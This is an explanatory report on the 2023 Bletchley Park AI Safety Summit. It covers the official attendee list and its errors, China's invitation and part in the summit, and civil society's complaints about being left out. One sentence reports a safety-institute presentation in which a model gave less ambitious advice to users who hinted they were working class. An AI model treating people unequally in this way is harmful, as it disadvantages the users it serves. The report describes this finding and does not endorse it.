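# Who Attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park

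## What the published list contains and what it leaves out

The UK government hosted the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting on the risks of artificial intelligence, on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the Buckinghamshire estate where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. According to the government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Michelle Donelan, who headed the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), opened the formal preparations in early September with Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's two representatives for the summit, Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black. The summit focused on frontier AI, the organisers' name for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. In its 4 September announcement, the government centred the agenda on risks that the most powerful systems create or significantly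 worsen, such as easier access to information that could undermine biosecurity. Clifford explained the timing to MPs a week after the summit, at a hearing recorded in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He said that developers would release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much as GPT-4, then the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, and that nobody, including the developers, could say beforehand what those models would be able to do.

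On 31 October, the day before the summit opened, the UK government published a list of the governments and organisations that had confirmed they would attend. The list is the main public record of who was at Bletchley Park, and it contains at least two errors.

### How places were allotted

About a month before the summit, Clifford announced on X that there would be about 100 attendees. In the thread, which Tech Monitor quoted, he said they would be roughly split between cabinet ministers, chief executives of companies building frontier AI, academics and representatives of international civil society, such as charities and campaign groups. He said numbers were capped because Bletchley Park is small and the organisers wanted a focused discussion rather than a conference on the scale of the UN climate talks, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'*. Many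 start-ups and investors had asked to come, but Clifford reserved the company places for firms building the most powerful models, arguing that those firms needed more scrutiny while companies with a narrower focus should be free to innovate.

The cap drew opposing complaints. Ryan Carrier, who runs the AI standards group ForHumanity, told Tech Monitor that the summit could become a "closed door, undemocratic meeting with industry". Ekaterina Almasque, a partner at the venture capital firm OpenOcean, thought too little of the industry would be represented because start-ups would be missing.

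Of Clifford's two reasons, the wish for focus is more convincing than the size of the building, which the government itself had chosen. Viscount Camrose, the minister responsible for AI, more or less conceded this in UKTN's *AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023), where he called the lack of space a "downside of Bletchley Park" but credited it with bringing "focus and discipline" to the choice of guests. The site could also be expanded. A volunteer recalled in *Scaling the summit*, an account from FCDO Services, the government agency that supports British diplomacy, that contractors put up more than ten temporary structures there, and the football stadium in Milton Keynes served as the accreditation and security centre. Some of that space must have gone to staff and press, but a somewhat larger meeting seems to have been physically possible.

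For most of October the public did not know who was coming. About two weeks before the opening, The Citizens, a non-profit that campaigns on democracy and data rights, asked DSIT for the list several times. DSIT replied that "we do not confirm attendees this far in advance" and called this entirely normal for such summits, according to Byline Times' *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government's AI Summit*. The reply was partly reasonable, because some guests were still deciding. As late as 23 October, the European Commission's vice-president Věra Jourová had an invitation but had not confirmed. But DSIT could have said whom it had invited, and it had made some of those decisions weeks earlier. The start-up publication Sifted had reported by 7 September, as UKTN recounted, that six of the EU's 27 member states had invitations: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain.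 Those six are the only EU members on the final list.

The Financial Times obtained a guest list, which amuz's blog post *Bletchley Park hosts an "AI" Summit* reproduced on 31 October 2023. It has 20 governments, and the official list has the same 20 plus seven more: Brazil, China, Israel, New Zealand, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. The newspaper's copy also included the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is not on the official list, and lacked UNESCO, which is. It was probably an earlier draft, in which case the organisers were still changing the list late in the preparations.

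DSIT added the official list to the UK government's introductory web page, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), on 31 October. That left less than a day for anyone to object to an omission before the summit opened.

### The 120 entries

The list, headed "confirmed attendees (governments and organisations)" in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 120 entries in four categories.

| Category | Entries | Who is in it |
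|---|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 | Ada Lovelace Institute, Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), African Commission on Human and People's Rights, Alan Turing Institute, Algorithmic Justice League, Alignment Research Center, Brookings Institution, Carnegie Endowment, Centre for the Governance of AI, Chinese Academy of Sciences, Future of Life Institute, Mozilla Foundation, National University of Cordoba, Open Philanthropy, RAND Corporation, Royal Society, Stanford University, University of Oxford, and 28 others |
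| Governments | 27 | Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, Philippines, Republic of Korea, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, United Arab Emirates, United States |
| Industry and related organisations | 40 | Alibaba, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Apollo Research, ARM, Darktrace, Eleuther AI, Frontier Model Forum, Google, Google DeepMind, Helsing, Hugging Face, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Nvidia, Omidyar Group, OpenAI, Palantir, Samsung Electronics, techUK, Tencent, xAI, and 17 others |
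| Multilateral organisations | 7 | Council of Europe, European Commission, Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, International Telecommunication Union, Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, UNESCO, United Nations |

Clifford had promised a rough split between four groups. The list merges two of them, academia and civil society, so readers can't check the split from the totals alone. The industry heading also covers more than technology companies. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 34 technology companies among the 40 industry entries; the other six included trade bodies such as techUK.

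Several entries are in odd categories. The list puts ARIA under academia and civil society, although it is a research funding agency of the British state and Clifford was its chair at the time. The same category includes the African Commission on Human and People's Rights, an organ of the African Union that would fit better among the multilateral organisations, and the Technology Innovation Institute, which the government of Abu Dhabi funds and which builds its own large language models. Apollo Research, then a non-profit that tested AI models for deceptive behaviour, is under industry, while the Alignment Research Center, another non-profit that had tested models for dangerous abilities, is under academia and civil society. The list also splits philanthropic organisations, with Open Philanthropy under academia and civil society and the Omidyar Group under industry.

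Some institutions also appear more than once. Google has an entry, and so does Google DeepMind, which is part of it. The University of Oxford and two of its departments, the Oxford Internet Institute and the Blavatnik School of Government, have separate entries. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, is listed under industry, while its research arm, Cohere for AI, is listed under academia and civil society. The number of independent institutions is therefore a little below 120, and the category totals give only rough proportions.

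### The list against the Bletchley Declaration

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) provides a check on the government entries. This statement on AI risks, agreed by the countries present on the first day of the summit, ends with the names of the 28 countries represented, plus the European Union. Twenty-six of the 28 are also on the list of confirmed attendees, but the United Kingdom and Chile are not. New Zealand is on the list but missing from the original declaration.

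The UK's absence from the list needs little explanation, since a host does not confirm its own attendance.

The published list omits Chile, although its government took part. *Opinión de Chile sobre la inteligencia artificial en el ámbito militar*, a later submission to the United Nations by Chile's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes the 2023 British summit among those in which Chile had participated. Chile may have confirmed too late to be listed, but the record does not show whether it did.

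New Zealand, by contrast, was a confirmed attendee but apparently did not attend. The country had just held an election and had only a caretaker government. Three days before the summit, its officials still expected to go and were discussing the appropriate level of representation with the British, according to *New Zealand representatives to join world-first global AI summit* (2023) from RNZ, the country's public broadcaster. On 3 November, RNZ's *A.I safety commitment signed by 29 countries, NZ not present at summit* (2023) reported that New Zealand had not signed because it had no representation there. (The 29 in the headline are 28 countries and the EU.) The organisers' statements are consistent with this. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that "every single nation represented at this summit" had signed, and Clifford told MPs that 28 countries attended,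 the same number that signed, so New Zealand could not have attended without signing.

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, however, listed New Zealand among the main participants in its summary of the summit, *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, KOMORI Takuo's Participation* (2023), published on 7 November. But the summary lists the same 27 governments and seven international organisations as the British list, and it also omits Chile and the host. The ministry seems to have copied the British list, so its summary is poor evidence of who attended.

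It is less certain why New Zealand dropped out. ITP, the country's professional body for information technology, wrote in *Responsible AI toolkits launched as nations release the Bletchley Declaration on AI* that the reason for the missing signature was unclear, but that the pending change of government might explain it. New Zealand joined the declaration almost a year later, on 23 October 2024.

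The list includes seven international organisations, but FCDO Services said that 28 countries and nine international organisations attended, and did not name them. Counting the African Commission, which the list puts in another group, as an international organisation would account for one of the two extra.

### People, invitations and refusals

The list has no personal names and does not show how large or senior each delegation was. Australia and Liverpool John Moores University each have one line. Australia's deputy prime minister and industry minister both attended, according to the FCDO Services volunteer who looked after them. The university's line presumably stands for a single expert, but a reader cannot tell who that was or whether the person spoke for the university.

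The list also leaves out anyone who was invited but declined. A week before the summit opened, UKTN expected South Africa's government to attend, but the country is on neither the list nor the declaration. It may have declined, the organisers may never have invited it, or the press report may have been mistaken. The public record does not show which explanation is correct, and the same is true for every company or charity whose absence critics noticed.

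The list also combines the summit's two days, though many of the organisations on it had no part in the smaller leaders' meeting that Sunak chaired on 2 November. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement on testing new models, is the better guide to that meeting. It lists ten countries (including the UK), the European Union and ten companies or company divisions.

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), issued at the end of the summit, gave the only official headcount. It put attendance at approximately 150 representatives over the two days, 50% more than Clifford's cap, but did not specify whom the figure covered. If each of the 120 entries accounted for one person, about 30 places would remain for second delegates and the British side, so the figure could plausibly count principals without their aides. DSIT's report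 to Parliament a week later, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (UK Parliament, 2023), gave the number of governments that signed the declaration but no headcount or attendance list.

On 22 November 2023 a Member of Parliament asked DSIT to publish both the invitation list and the attendance list. Saqib Bhatti, then a minister in the department, replied on 28 November that a list of the organisations "which attended" was already public (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Summit*, 2023). He did not address the request for the invitation list. His description of the public list was also inaccurate, as the cases of Chile and New Zealand show.

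Andrew Western, a Labour MP whom StreetGuide's *AI Safety Summit* (2024) identifies as the questioner, tried again in January and asked for the names of the people who had attended. In his answer of 24 January 2024, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Summit* (2024), Bhatti this time correctly described the published list as giving the governments and organisations that had confirmed their attendance before the summit. He promised a more detailed list "in due course" and attributed the delay to compliance with the GDPR, the data protection law. That is a fair reason for care over the names of private individuals, but it does not explain why DSIT could not release the list of invited organisations, which need not contain personal data.

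The next summit was held in Seoul in May 2024. Three weeks later, the UK government updated its *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) participants list, which included the UK but again listed only governments and organisations. The Bletchley page has not been updated since 31 October 2023, and no more detailed list has come to light.

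## China's invitation and its part in the summit

China was not on the guest list the Financial Times obtained, although the UK had invited it by mid-September. Ministers spent much of the autumn defending the invitation but never fully explained its scope.

### From invitation to acceptance

Sunak had at first said that the summit would be open to "like-minded" countries. The United States, Japan and the European Union reportedly resisted including China early on, but the evidence for this is thin. Sumability's *China expected at UK AI summit despite pushback from allies*, a short summary of a press report, names no official and gives no reasons for the resistance. According to the summary, the UK was looking for a way to involve China without upsetting its allies, possibly by limiting China to policy discussions and keeping it away from the diplomatic events. Jeremy Hunt, then chancellor,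 said that the government would not invite China to every part of the summit.

On 16 September the Guardian reported that Sunak might go as far as barring Chinese officials from half of it. Stacey and Milmo (2023), in *Sunak may ban China from half of AI summit amid spying concerns*, wrote that Downing Street had already sent the invitation. It had drawn criticism after the news that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China. (The researcher said he was completely innocent.)

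Three days later the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed the invitation. He said the UK could not protect its public from the risks of AI "if we exclude one of the leading nations in ...". *China invited to Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (Hughes, 2023) reported that Sunak's representatives were still working out with Beijing how China would take part. When journalists asked whether China now counted as like-minded, Sunak's spokesman replied that it was an authoritarian country and a significant challenge, and that the government engaged with it only when this served the British public.

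On the day of Cleverly's announcement, a member of Parliament asked DSIT what assessment it had made of the invitation's effect on national security. The department did not mention any assessment in its answer of 17 October, in UK Parliament's *China* (2023). It repeated Cleverly's argument almost word for word and concluded that inviting China was in the national interest.

On the morning of 26 October, Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told BBC radio that China had accepted the invitation, but that the government would "wait and see who actually turns up", according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023). Sunak defended the invitation at the Royal Society later that day, saying there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers (Sunak, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He said that inviting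 China was not easy but was the right thing to do.

Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, published a letter the same day asking him to withdraw the invitation. The letter emerged after Sunak's speech, according to City A.M.'s *'No reasonable person' can expect China to play by AI rules*, although people often describe his words as a reply to her. Truss wrote that the Chinese state had used technology to help oppress millions of people and saw AI as a means of state control. She pointed out that Dowden, as digital secretary in 2020, had ordered equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei to be removed from Britain's 5G networks, and argued that the same caution should have applied to the guest list. She also doubted that China would abide by anything it agreed to at the summit.

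Conservative critics of Beijing did not all share Liz Truss's objection to the invitation. *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) quoted the former party leader Iain Duncan Smith, who said the government's stance "smells of appeasement". But Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who had pressed for a harder line on China, called the invitation "broadly good news". He accepted that China might come to see what everyone else was doing and then go its own way, but thought it would be a mistake to exclude the country before talks began.

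Even then, it was uncertain whether a Chinese delegation would come. On 17 October the United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, and Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), published two days before the summit, suggested that Beijing was keeping open the option of withdrawing late.

### Wu Zhaohui's speech

Five of the 120 entries on the UK government's published list are Chinese or based in China: the Chinese government, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Baidu, which made what was then China's best-known rival to ChatGPT, is not on the list. The list does not show whether Baidu declined an invitation or never received one.

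Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology, led China's delegation. He spoke at the opening plenary on 1 November, on the same stage as Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary. RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) reported that he said China would work with Western governments to manage the risks of AI. According to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, the delegation also promoted the Global AI Governance Initiative at the summit, which President Xi Jinping had launched two weeks earlier, and asked for developing countries to have a larger say in how the world governs AI.

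Wu was more pointed elsewhere in the speech, saying that "all nations have the right to develop and use artificial intelligence technology". In *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall and Gordon, 2023), Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took this as a reference to the American chip restrictions. Wu also defended the open release of AI models, which lets anyone download and adapt them. Drexel noted that China benefits from this, while some people in the West had begun to retreat from it for fear of misuse.

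China joined the Bletchley Declaration the same day. The following afternoon Sunak presented this as vindication. He said some people had opposed inviting China and others had said the UK would never reach an agreement with it, and "both were wrong". China's signature proved the second group wrong, but it did not disprove Truss's complaint that China would sign the declaration and then ignore it.

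### Where was Wu on 2 November?

Before the summit, Forrest and Devlin reported that the UK would not invite Chinese officials to the second day. The public proceedings on 2 November seemed to confirm this. Britain did not name China among the "like-minded" participants in the second-day leaders' meeting, and Wu did not appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph. At the closing news conference, a journalist asked Sunak why he had excluded China from the final day. Sunak did not answer directly, saying only that he had achieved what he wanted, with China engaged in the process.

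A day later the Chinese science ministry told Reuters that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on the Thursday after all (*China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not Acknowledge*, 2023). Asked why he had been missing from the public events, the ministry told reporters to contact the British. A British spokesperson declined to comment on the participation of individual countries.

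The two accounts are compatible if Wu was in a different room from Sunak. The UK government's programme, published on 16 October, split the second day into two parallel strands. Sunak would convene a small group of governments, companies and experts, while Donelan would "reconvene international counterparts to agree next steps". China was not among the participants announced for Sunak's first session, which The National (2023) listed as the United States, the EU, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the United Nations, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining by video.

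Donelan's strand of the second day's roundtables would have been a natural place for a vice minister of science. *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the UK government's summary of those roundtables, describes a discussion she chaired on cooperation after the summit. It included a call for countries to nominate members of the panel advising on a new international report on the science of AI. China had as much reason to take part as any other country that had signed the declaration, but the summary names only the British chairs.

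Later accounts agree that the Chinese delegation stayed for the second day but differ on which meetings it attended. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post said Chinese officials were at Bletchley on both days but that the UK had left them out of one public meeting on the safety and security risks of AI. In *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, Hall and Ray (2023) placed Wu at "closed-door government leaders' meetings", without saying how they knew. Reuters referred to a leaders' meeting in its headline but a ministerial meeting in the text. The ministry itself claimed less. Wu most likely joined the ministers rather than Sunak's group, but no British document confirms this.

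Why Britain kept quiet about it is less clear. Only one of the explanations in circulation comes from a named official. On 1 November, the day before the meeting, Dowden told Bloomberg TV that like-minded countries were working together in some sessions, "so it might not be appropriate for China to join". That explains why the UK would keep China out of a particular session, but not why it would say nothing about Wu's presence in another.

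Reuters suggested that diplomatic rank could account for the photograph. Wu was junior to the US vice president and the president of the European Commission, who were both with Sunak that day. This is still a guess, and no official has given it as the reason.

Reuters also reported speculation that Britain wanted to show a united front, since China had not backed the safety-testing statement. The UK government's published list of backers confirms that China was absent, but the link between this absence and Britain's silence is conjecture. The Chinese ministry would not say why it had not agreed to the statement, and it isn't known whether the UK asked it to. Of the 28 countries in the Bletchley Declaration, 18 are missing from the safety-testing statement, including China. Sunak may also have preferred not to draw attention to China's presence among the MPs who had attacked the invitation,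 though this too is a guess.

### Was it right to invite China?

Cleverly and Sunak each made the case for the invitation in a sentence or two. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation on the published list, made a fuller case. Some months before the summit, it held a small workshop for experts, without government involvement and under a rule that kept most speakers anonymous. Garfinkel and Heim set out the ideas raised there in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*

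They argued that powerful AI could pose dangers across borders. If China did not adopt responsible safety policies, it could threaten the security of every other state, however careful the others were. Restrictions on chip exports would probably only delay China's ability to build high-risk models. The usual venues for international talks, such as the G7 and the OECD, would exclude China by default, and the United Nations might struggle to make progress, so the summit might be a rare opportunity. That opportunity might also be brief, because Chinese AI policy was still taking shape and Beijing would be more willing to accept international rules that it had helped to write.

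Several workshop participants took this view, and one disagreed. Garfinkel and Heim recorded practical objections to the invitation. China's presence might put off other guests and lead to more quarrels, and some subjects might be harder to discuss freely with Chinese officials in the room. Garfinkel and Heim did not say how many people took part, so the split is a poor measure of expert opinion, but it shows that a specialist could share the worry about AI risk and still oppose the invitation.

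The strength of the case for inviting China depends partly on how advanced Chinese AI was in 2023. Jeffrey Ding, a scholar of Chinese technology at George Washington University, told Henshall and Gordon that China and the United States were the two major players in some frontier models. He also said that ChatGPT sometimes outperformed Baidu's chatbot even in Chinese. The invitation therefore rested more on what Chinese models might soon do than on their existing abilities, which is reasonable for a summit about future systems.

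Truss's point about surveillance had a factual basis. Sihao Huang, a researcher at Oxford, told Henshall and Gordon that China was doing cutting-edge work on computer vision and using it for domestic surveillance, somewhat against the values in international agreements it had signed. This is a good reason not to treat China as a like-minded partner, but a weaker reason to keep it out of talks on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The UK wanted China's cooperation on those risks because it did not trust China to be careful on its own. The comparison with Huawei has a similar weakness, because equipment inside a phone network could give a foreign state lasting access to it, whereas a delegate at a conference learns only what the other delegates choose to say.

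Her doubt that China would keep an agreement is more serious, and experts who followed the summit were divided on it. Drexel said American diplomats often complained that China put its rivalry with the United States ahead of common problems such as climate change and space debris. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, answered that the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 while on bad terms. His example shows that rivals can cooperate on a narrow shared interest. But that treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept international inspections, and the Bletchley Declaration has no means of checking on anyone. It also has no binding obligations, so China could hardly break it, and the UK risked little by letting China sign.

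There were some signs of real concern about AI safety in China. On 26 October several Chinese academics, among them the computer scientist Andrew Yao, co-signed a paper calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Drexel suspected they had cleared it with officials first. He thought this might mean Beijing was worried about the risks, or that joining the safety discussion gave China time to develop its own AI.

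The UK addressed the worry about candour by holding part of the summit without China. In September, Bradford (2023) had described a choice between inviting China and hosting a more exclusive gathering of democracies. The government in effect did both, with a broad first day and a narrower leaders' meeting on the second. Garfinkel and Heim had foreseen that side meetings could reduce the problem. The approach seems to have worked, since the governments in Sunak's group agreed on a safety-testing statement that was more specific than the declaration.

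Chinese state media objected to this arrangement well before the summit. China Daily's *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023), an editorial published the day after the Guardian's report, blamed anti-China forces in London. Experts quoted in the Global Times said the British government was giving in to hawks in Parliament and that this made it hard for China to take the government seriously. On the eve of the summit, Global Times' *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance* (2023) treated the invitation as proof of China's importance, though the observers it quoted doubted that the meeting would achieve much. The critics had a point about the mixed message, as the UK was asking China to share responsibility for AI safety while keeping it out of the talks on testing. But China still attended and signed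 the declaration, so partial inclusion seems to have done the UK little harm beyond an awkward news conference.

China also took part in the next summit, held in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's list of participants includes China, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI. According to the UK government's programme, the organisers again held a leaders' session for a limited number of participants on the first day and a ministers' session on the second. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the French presidency published. The United Kingdom and the United States did not sign it.

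## The places given to civil society

Charities, trade unions and campaign groups complained about the people the government had not invited. Academia and civil society share a category in the list of confirmed attendees. It is the largest of the four, with 46 entries, but most of them are academic.

### Sorting the 46 entries

The UK government did not separate professors from campaigners, so any breakdown depends on how they are sorted. The table groups each entry by its main activity. Departments and centres count as universities, and AI safety organisations are those that work mainly on the dangers of advanced AI.

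| Group | Entries | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and their institutes | 18 | Berkman Center (Harvard), Blavatnik School of Government, Columbia, ETH AI Center, Liverpool John Moores, Mila, National University of Cordoba, National University of Singapore, Oxford Internet Institute, Stanford Cyber Policy Institute, Stanford, Université de Montréal, University College Cork, Birmingham, California (Berkeley), Oxford, Southern California, Virginia |
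| Academies and research bodies | 8 | Alan Turing Institute, ARIA, British Academy, Chinese Academy of Sciences, Institute for Advanced Study, Responsible AI UK, Royal Society, Technology Innovation Institute |
| Think tanks | 5 | Ada Lovelace Institute, Brookings Institution, Carnegie Endowment, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, RAND Corporation |
| AI safety organisations | 5 | Alignment Research Center, Centre for AI Safety, Centre for the Governance of AI, Concordia AI, Future of Life Institute |
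| Groups that campaign on rights or present harms | 5 | AI Now Institute, Algorithmic Justice League, Centre for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla Foundation, Real ML |
| Funders | 1 | Open Philanthropy |
| Hard to place | 4 | African Commission on Human and People's Rights, Cohere for AI, Collective Intelligence Project, Partnership on AI |

Several entries could go in other groups. Mila is a research institute in Montreal with close ties to the universities there, and moving it would leave 17 entries in the first group. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is a British think tank, but it studies extreme risks and could go with the AI safety organisations. The Ada Lovelace Institute researches how data and AI affect people, so it could go with the campaigners. Real ML is grouped with the campaigners mainly because it signed their joint statement during the summit. Four entries fit none of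 the groups. The African Commission defends rights as an official body, the Collective Intelligence Project works on giving the public a say over AI, the Partnership on AI has both companies and charities as partners, and Cohere for AI belongs to a company.

Campaigners and AI safety organisations had about the same number of places. The campaigners had eight of the 46 entries, on a generous count that includes the Ada Lovelace Institute, the African Commission and the Collective Intelligence Project. The AI safety organisations had seven, counting the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of their field.

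Emran Mian, the DSIT official in charge of digital technologies, made a similar point to MPs a week after the summit. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), he called the divide between groups focused on present risks and those focused on existential risks "massively oversold". He did not think the listed organisations were interested in only one kind of risk. The breakdown supports this, but that does not help organisations that belonged to neither camp.

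The list includes no trade union or consumer organisation under any heading. The industry category includes techUK, which represents technology companies, but no body that represents their workers. In the University of Oxford's *Expert comment*, Mari Sako, a professor of management, was struck to see no explicit role at the summit for professional associations, which help set the informal rules by which their members build and use AI.

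### The open letter

On 30 October, two days before the summit opened, a group of organisations and individuals published an open letter to Rishi Sunak. Three bodies coordinated it: Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; Open Rights Group, which works on digital rights; and the Trades Union Congress, a federation of 48 British unions with 5.5 million members.

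The TUC published the full text, in which the signatories made two complaints. The first was that the summit had pushed aside the workers and communities whom AI affects most, and that the government had involved civil society in only a "selective and limited" way. They asked for those communities to have an "equal seat at the table". The second was that the summit was preoccupied with remote existential risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wanted to discuss harms that were already happening, such as employers firing people by algorithm, lenders profiling applicants by postcode, and police using discredited software to predict crime.

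The coordinators' press release, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, which Cantwell-Corn published for Connected by Data, names the main signatories, including Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Consumers International, and American, European and international union federations. None of these organisations is on the published list. The release puts the total at more than 100, but its first line refers to "organisations, experts and campaigners" and a later one to civil society organisations alone, so the number of organisations may have been below 100.

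Some of the individuals had held official advisory posts. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* named Tabitha Goldstaub, a former chair of the government's AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor and former interim chair of a government advisory board on data ethics.

Two of the organisations in the release, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, also had places at the summit, so the letter was not purely a protest by outsiders. Both could consistently attend and sign, because an organisation can accept an invitation and still think the government invited too few others. Their places do show that "exclusion", the word the coordinators used in their press release, was too strong for civil society as a whole, though it was accurate for the unions.

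Reports also differ over whether the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, was a signatory. The British Safety Council said it was, but the coordinators, who were in a better position to know, claimed only "individuals associated to" the institute. The difference matters because the institute was on the published list and had helped the government run its events before the summit, so its signature would have meant that one of the organisers' partners was protesting.

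### Would unions have belonged at this summit?

Frances O'Grady, a former head of the TUC who sits in the House of Lords, asked the government whether it planned to invite the TUC to the summit. Parallel Parliament's *Employment* (2023) reproduces the reply that Viscount Camrose gave for the government on 26 October. He did not mention an invitation, but said the summit was "not focused on AI's impact on the labour market and workers' rights", though the government took those subjects very seriously. He also thanked union representatives for their engagement so far.

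If that is a full answer, the complaint about missing people depends on the complaint about the agenda, since unions would have had little to add to a meeting on frontier risks. Some critics treated the two complaints as separate. Luminate, a foundation whose parent, the Omidyar Group, was on the published list, described the frontier focus and the limited attendance as separate "flawed choices". Amnesty International UK concentrated on the agenda, which its spokeswoman Damini Satija said favoured the technology industry's interests.

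Camrose's answer is weaker because the summit went beyond biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Clifford told MPs that one set of discussions covered the risks of building AI into society, including bias and discrimination. Researchers from the new AI Safety Institute, the government body set up to test advanced models, opened each roundtable with a presentation. One presentation showed that a model gave less ambitious advice when a message contained hints that the user was working class.

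Unions and consumer groups deal with that kind of treatment all the time, and they could have contributed to the session without any change to the programme. They had a much weaker claim to a place in the talks on biological weapons. The complaint about who was missing therefore holds for part of the summit even under the existing agenda, but the demand for an equal seat throughout depends on a broader one.

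At least one minister at Bletchley agreed with the unions. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, told Computer Weekly on the first day that she wanted more trade unions, workers and "ordinary people" at future summits, because the participants were discussing AI's consequences for society as well as its risks. She also wanted more voices from the Global South. Only one of the 46 entries is based in Africa and one in Latin America.

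### The participants' communique

Some of the civil society guests made their own protest from inside the summit. On 1 November, before it ended, 12 signatories issued the statement in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023). Seven were organisations: the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, RealML and Responsible AI UK. Five were individuals: Alondra Nelson, Camille François, Chinasa Okolo, Deborah Raji and Marietje Schaake.

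Their main demand was regulation. They wanted governments first to enforce the laws that already applied to AI, and then to pass new ones that would

- require independent testing of AI systems at every stage of development and use;
- establish who is liable when a system causes harm, and how the people affected can obtain redress;
- give regulators the power to impose sanctions.

The signatories rejected voluntary measures as a substitute for regulation and pointed to aviation, cars and the life sciences as industries where safety rules had made innovation possible. Sunak, their host, disagreed. He had said on 26 October that the UK would not rush to regulate, and asked how it could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. The signatories replied, in effect, that a decade of evidence on existing systems was enough to start regulating.

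They also set conditions for the research institutes that governments were about to create. They wanted researchers to study AI where people use it as well as in the laboratory, and they wanted research meant to inform policy to be independent of the industry. They also wanted regulators and researchers, rather than companies, to set the terms on which outside evaluators get access to data and systems.

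The civil society attendees who signed the statement wrote that the government had invited "only a small subset" of the civil society groups working on AI, so their views were those of "a limited few". The open letter had already made this point, but it carries more weight from people who had places, because they had nothing to gain by making it. They had also heard part of the discussion, whereas the open letter was written before the summit. The signatories included both the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which works on extreme risks, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, so concern about future dangers was evidently compatible with a demand to regulate present ones.

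The communique also gives some of the personal names that DSIT left out. Nelson signed with the Institute for Advanced Study as her affiliation and Okolo with the Brookings Institution, so the list's entries for those two organisations presumably refer to them. But the communique represents the view of one part of the category, since its signatories have links to only about 13 of the 46 entries and none of the five AI safety organisations in the table signed.

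The Partnership on AI's *UK AI Safety Summit*, a blog post by the chair of a roundtable on what national policymakers should do, is more positive. It praises the "remarkable civil society contingent" and the global range of governments, but adds that such gatherings always bring to mind who is not in the room. The president of the Carnegie Endowment chaired another roundtable. Civil society guests therefore had more than a token role, chairing at least two of the first day's eight roundtables.

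Hannah O'Rourke, in Progress' *Sunak’s AI Safety Summit*, doubted that the invited groups would be listened to, because the companies had far more money and reach. The official record is mixed on whether they were. In the chair's summary, the UK government noted that multiple participants thought voluntary commitments would need a legal or regulatory footing "in due course", and that participants on both days wanted present harms tackled with the same urgency as frontier risks. These views are close to what the communique asked for, but the summary does not name the speakers, and Mian told MPs the following week that the government saw no need for an AI bill.

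### The events before the summit

The government's other defence was that people without a place had been able to contribute before the summit. This programme of consultation started late. When an MP asked in July what consultation DSIT had held with civil society about the summit, the minister Paul Scully cited only a consultation on the white paper about domestic AI regulation, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

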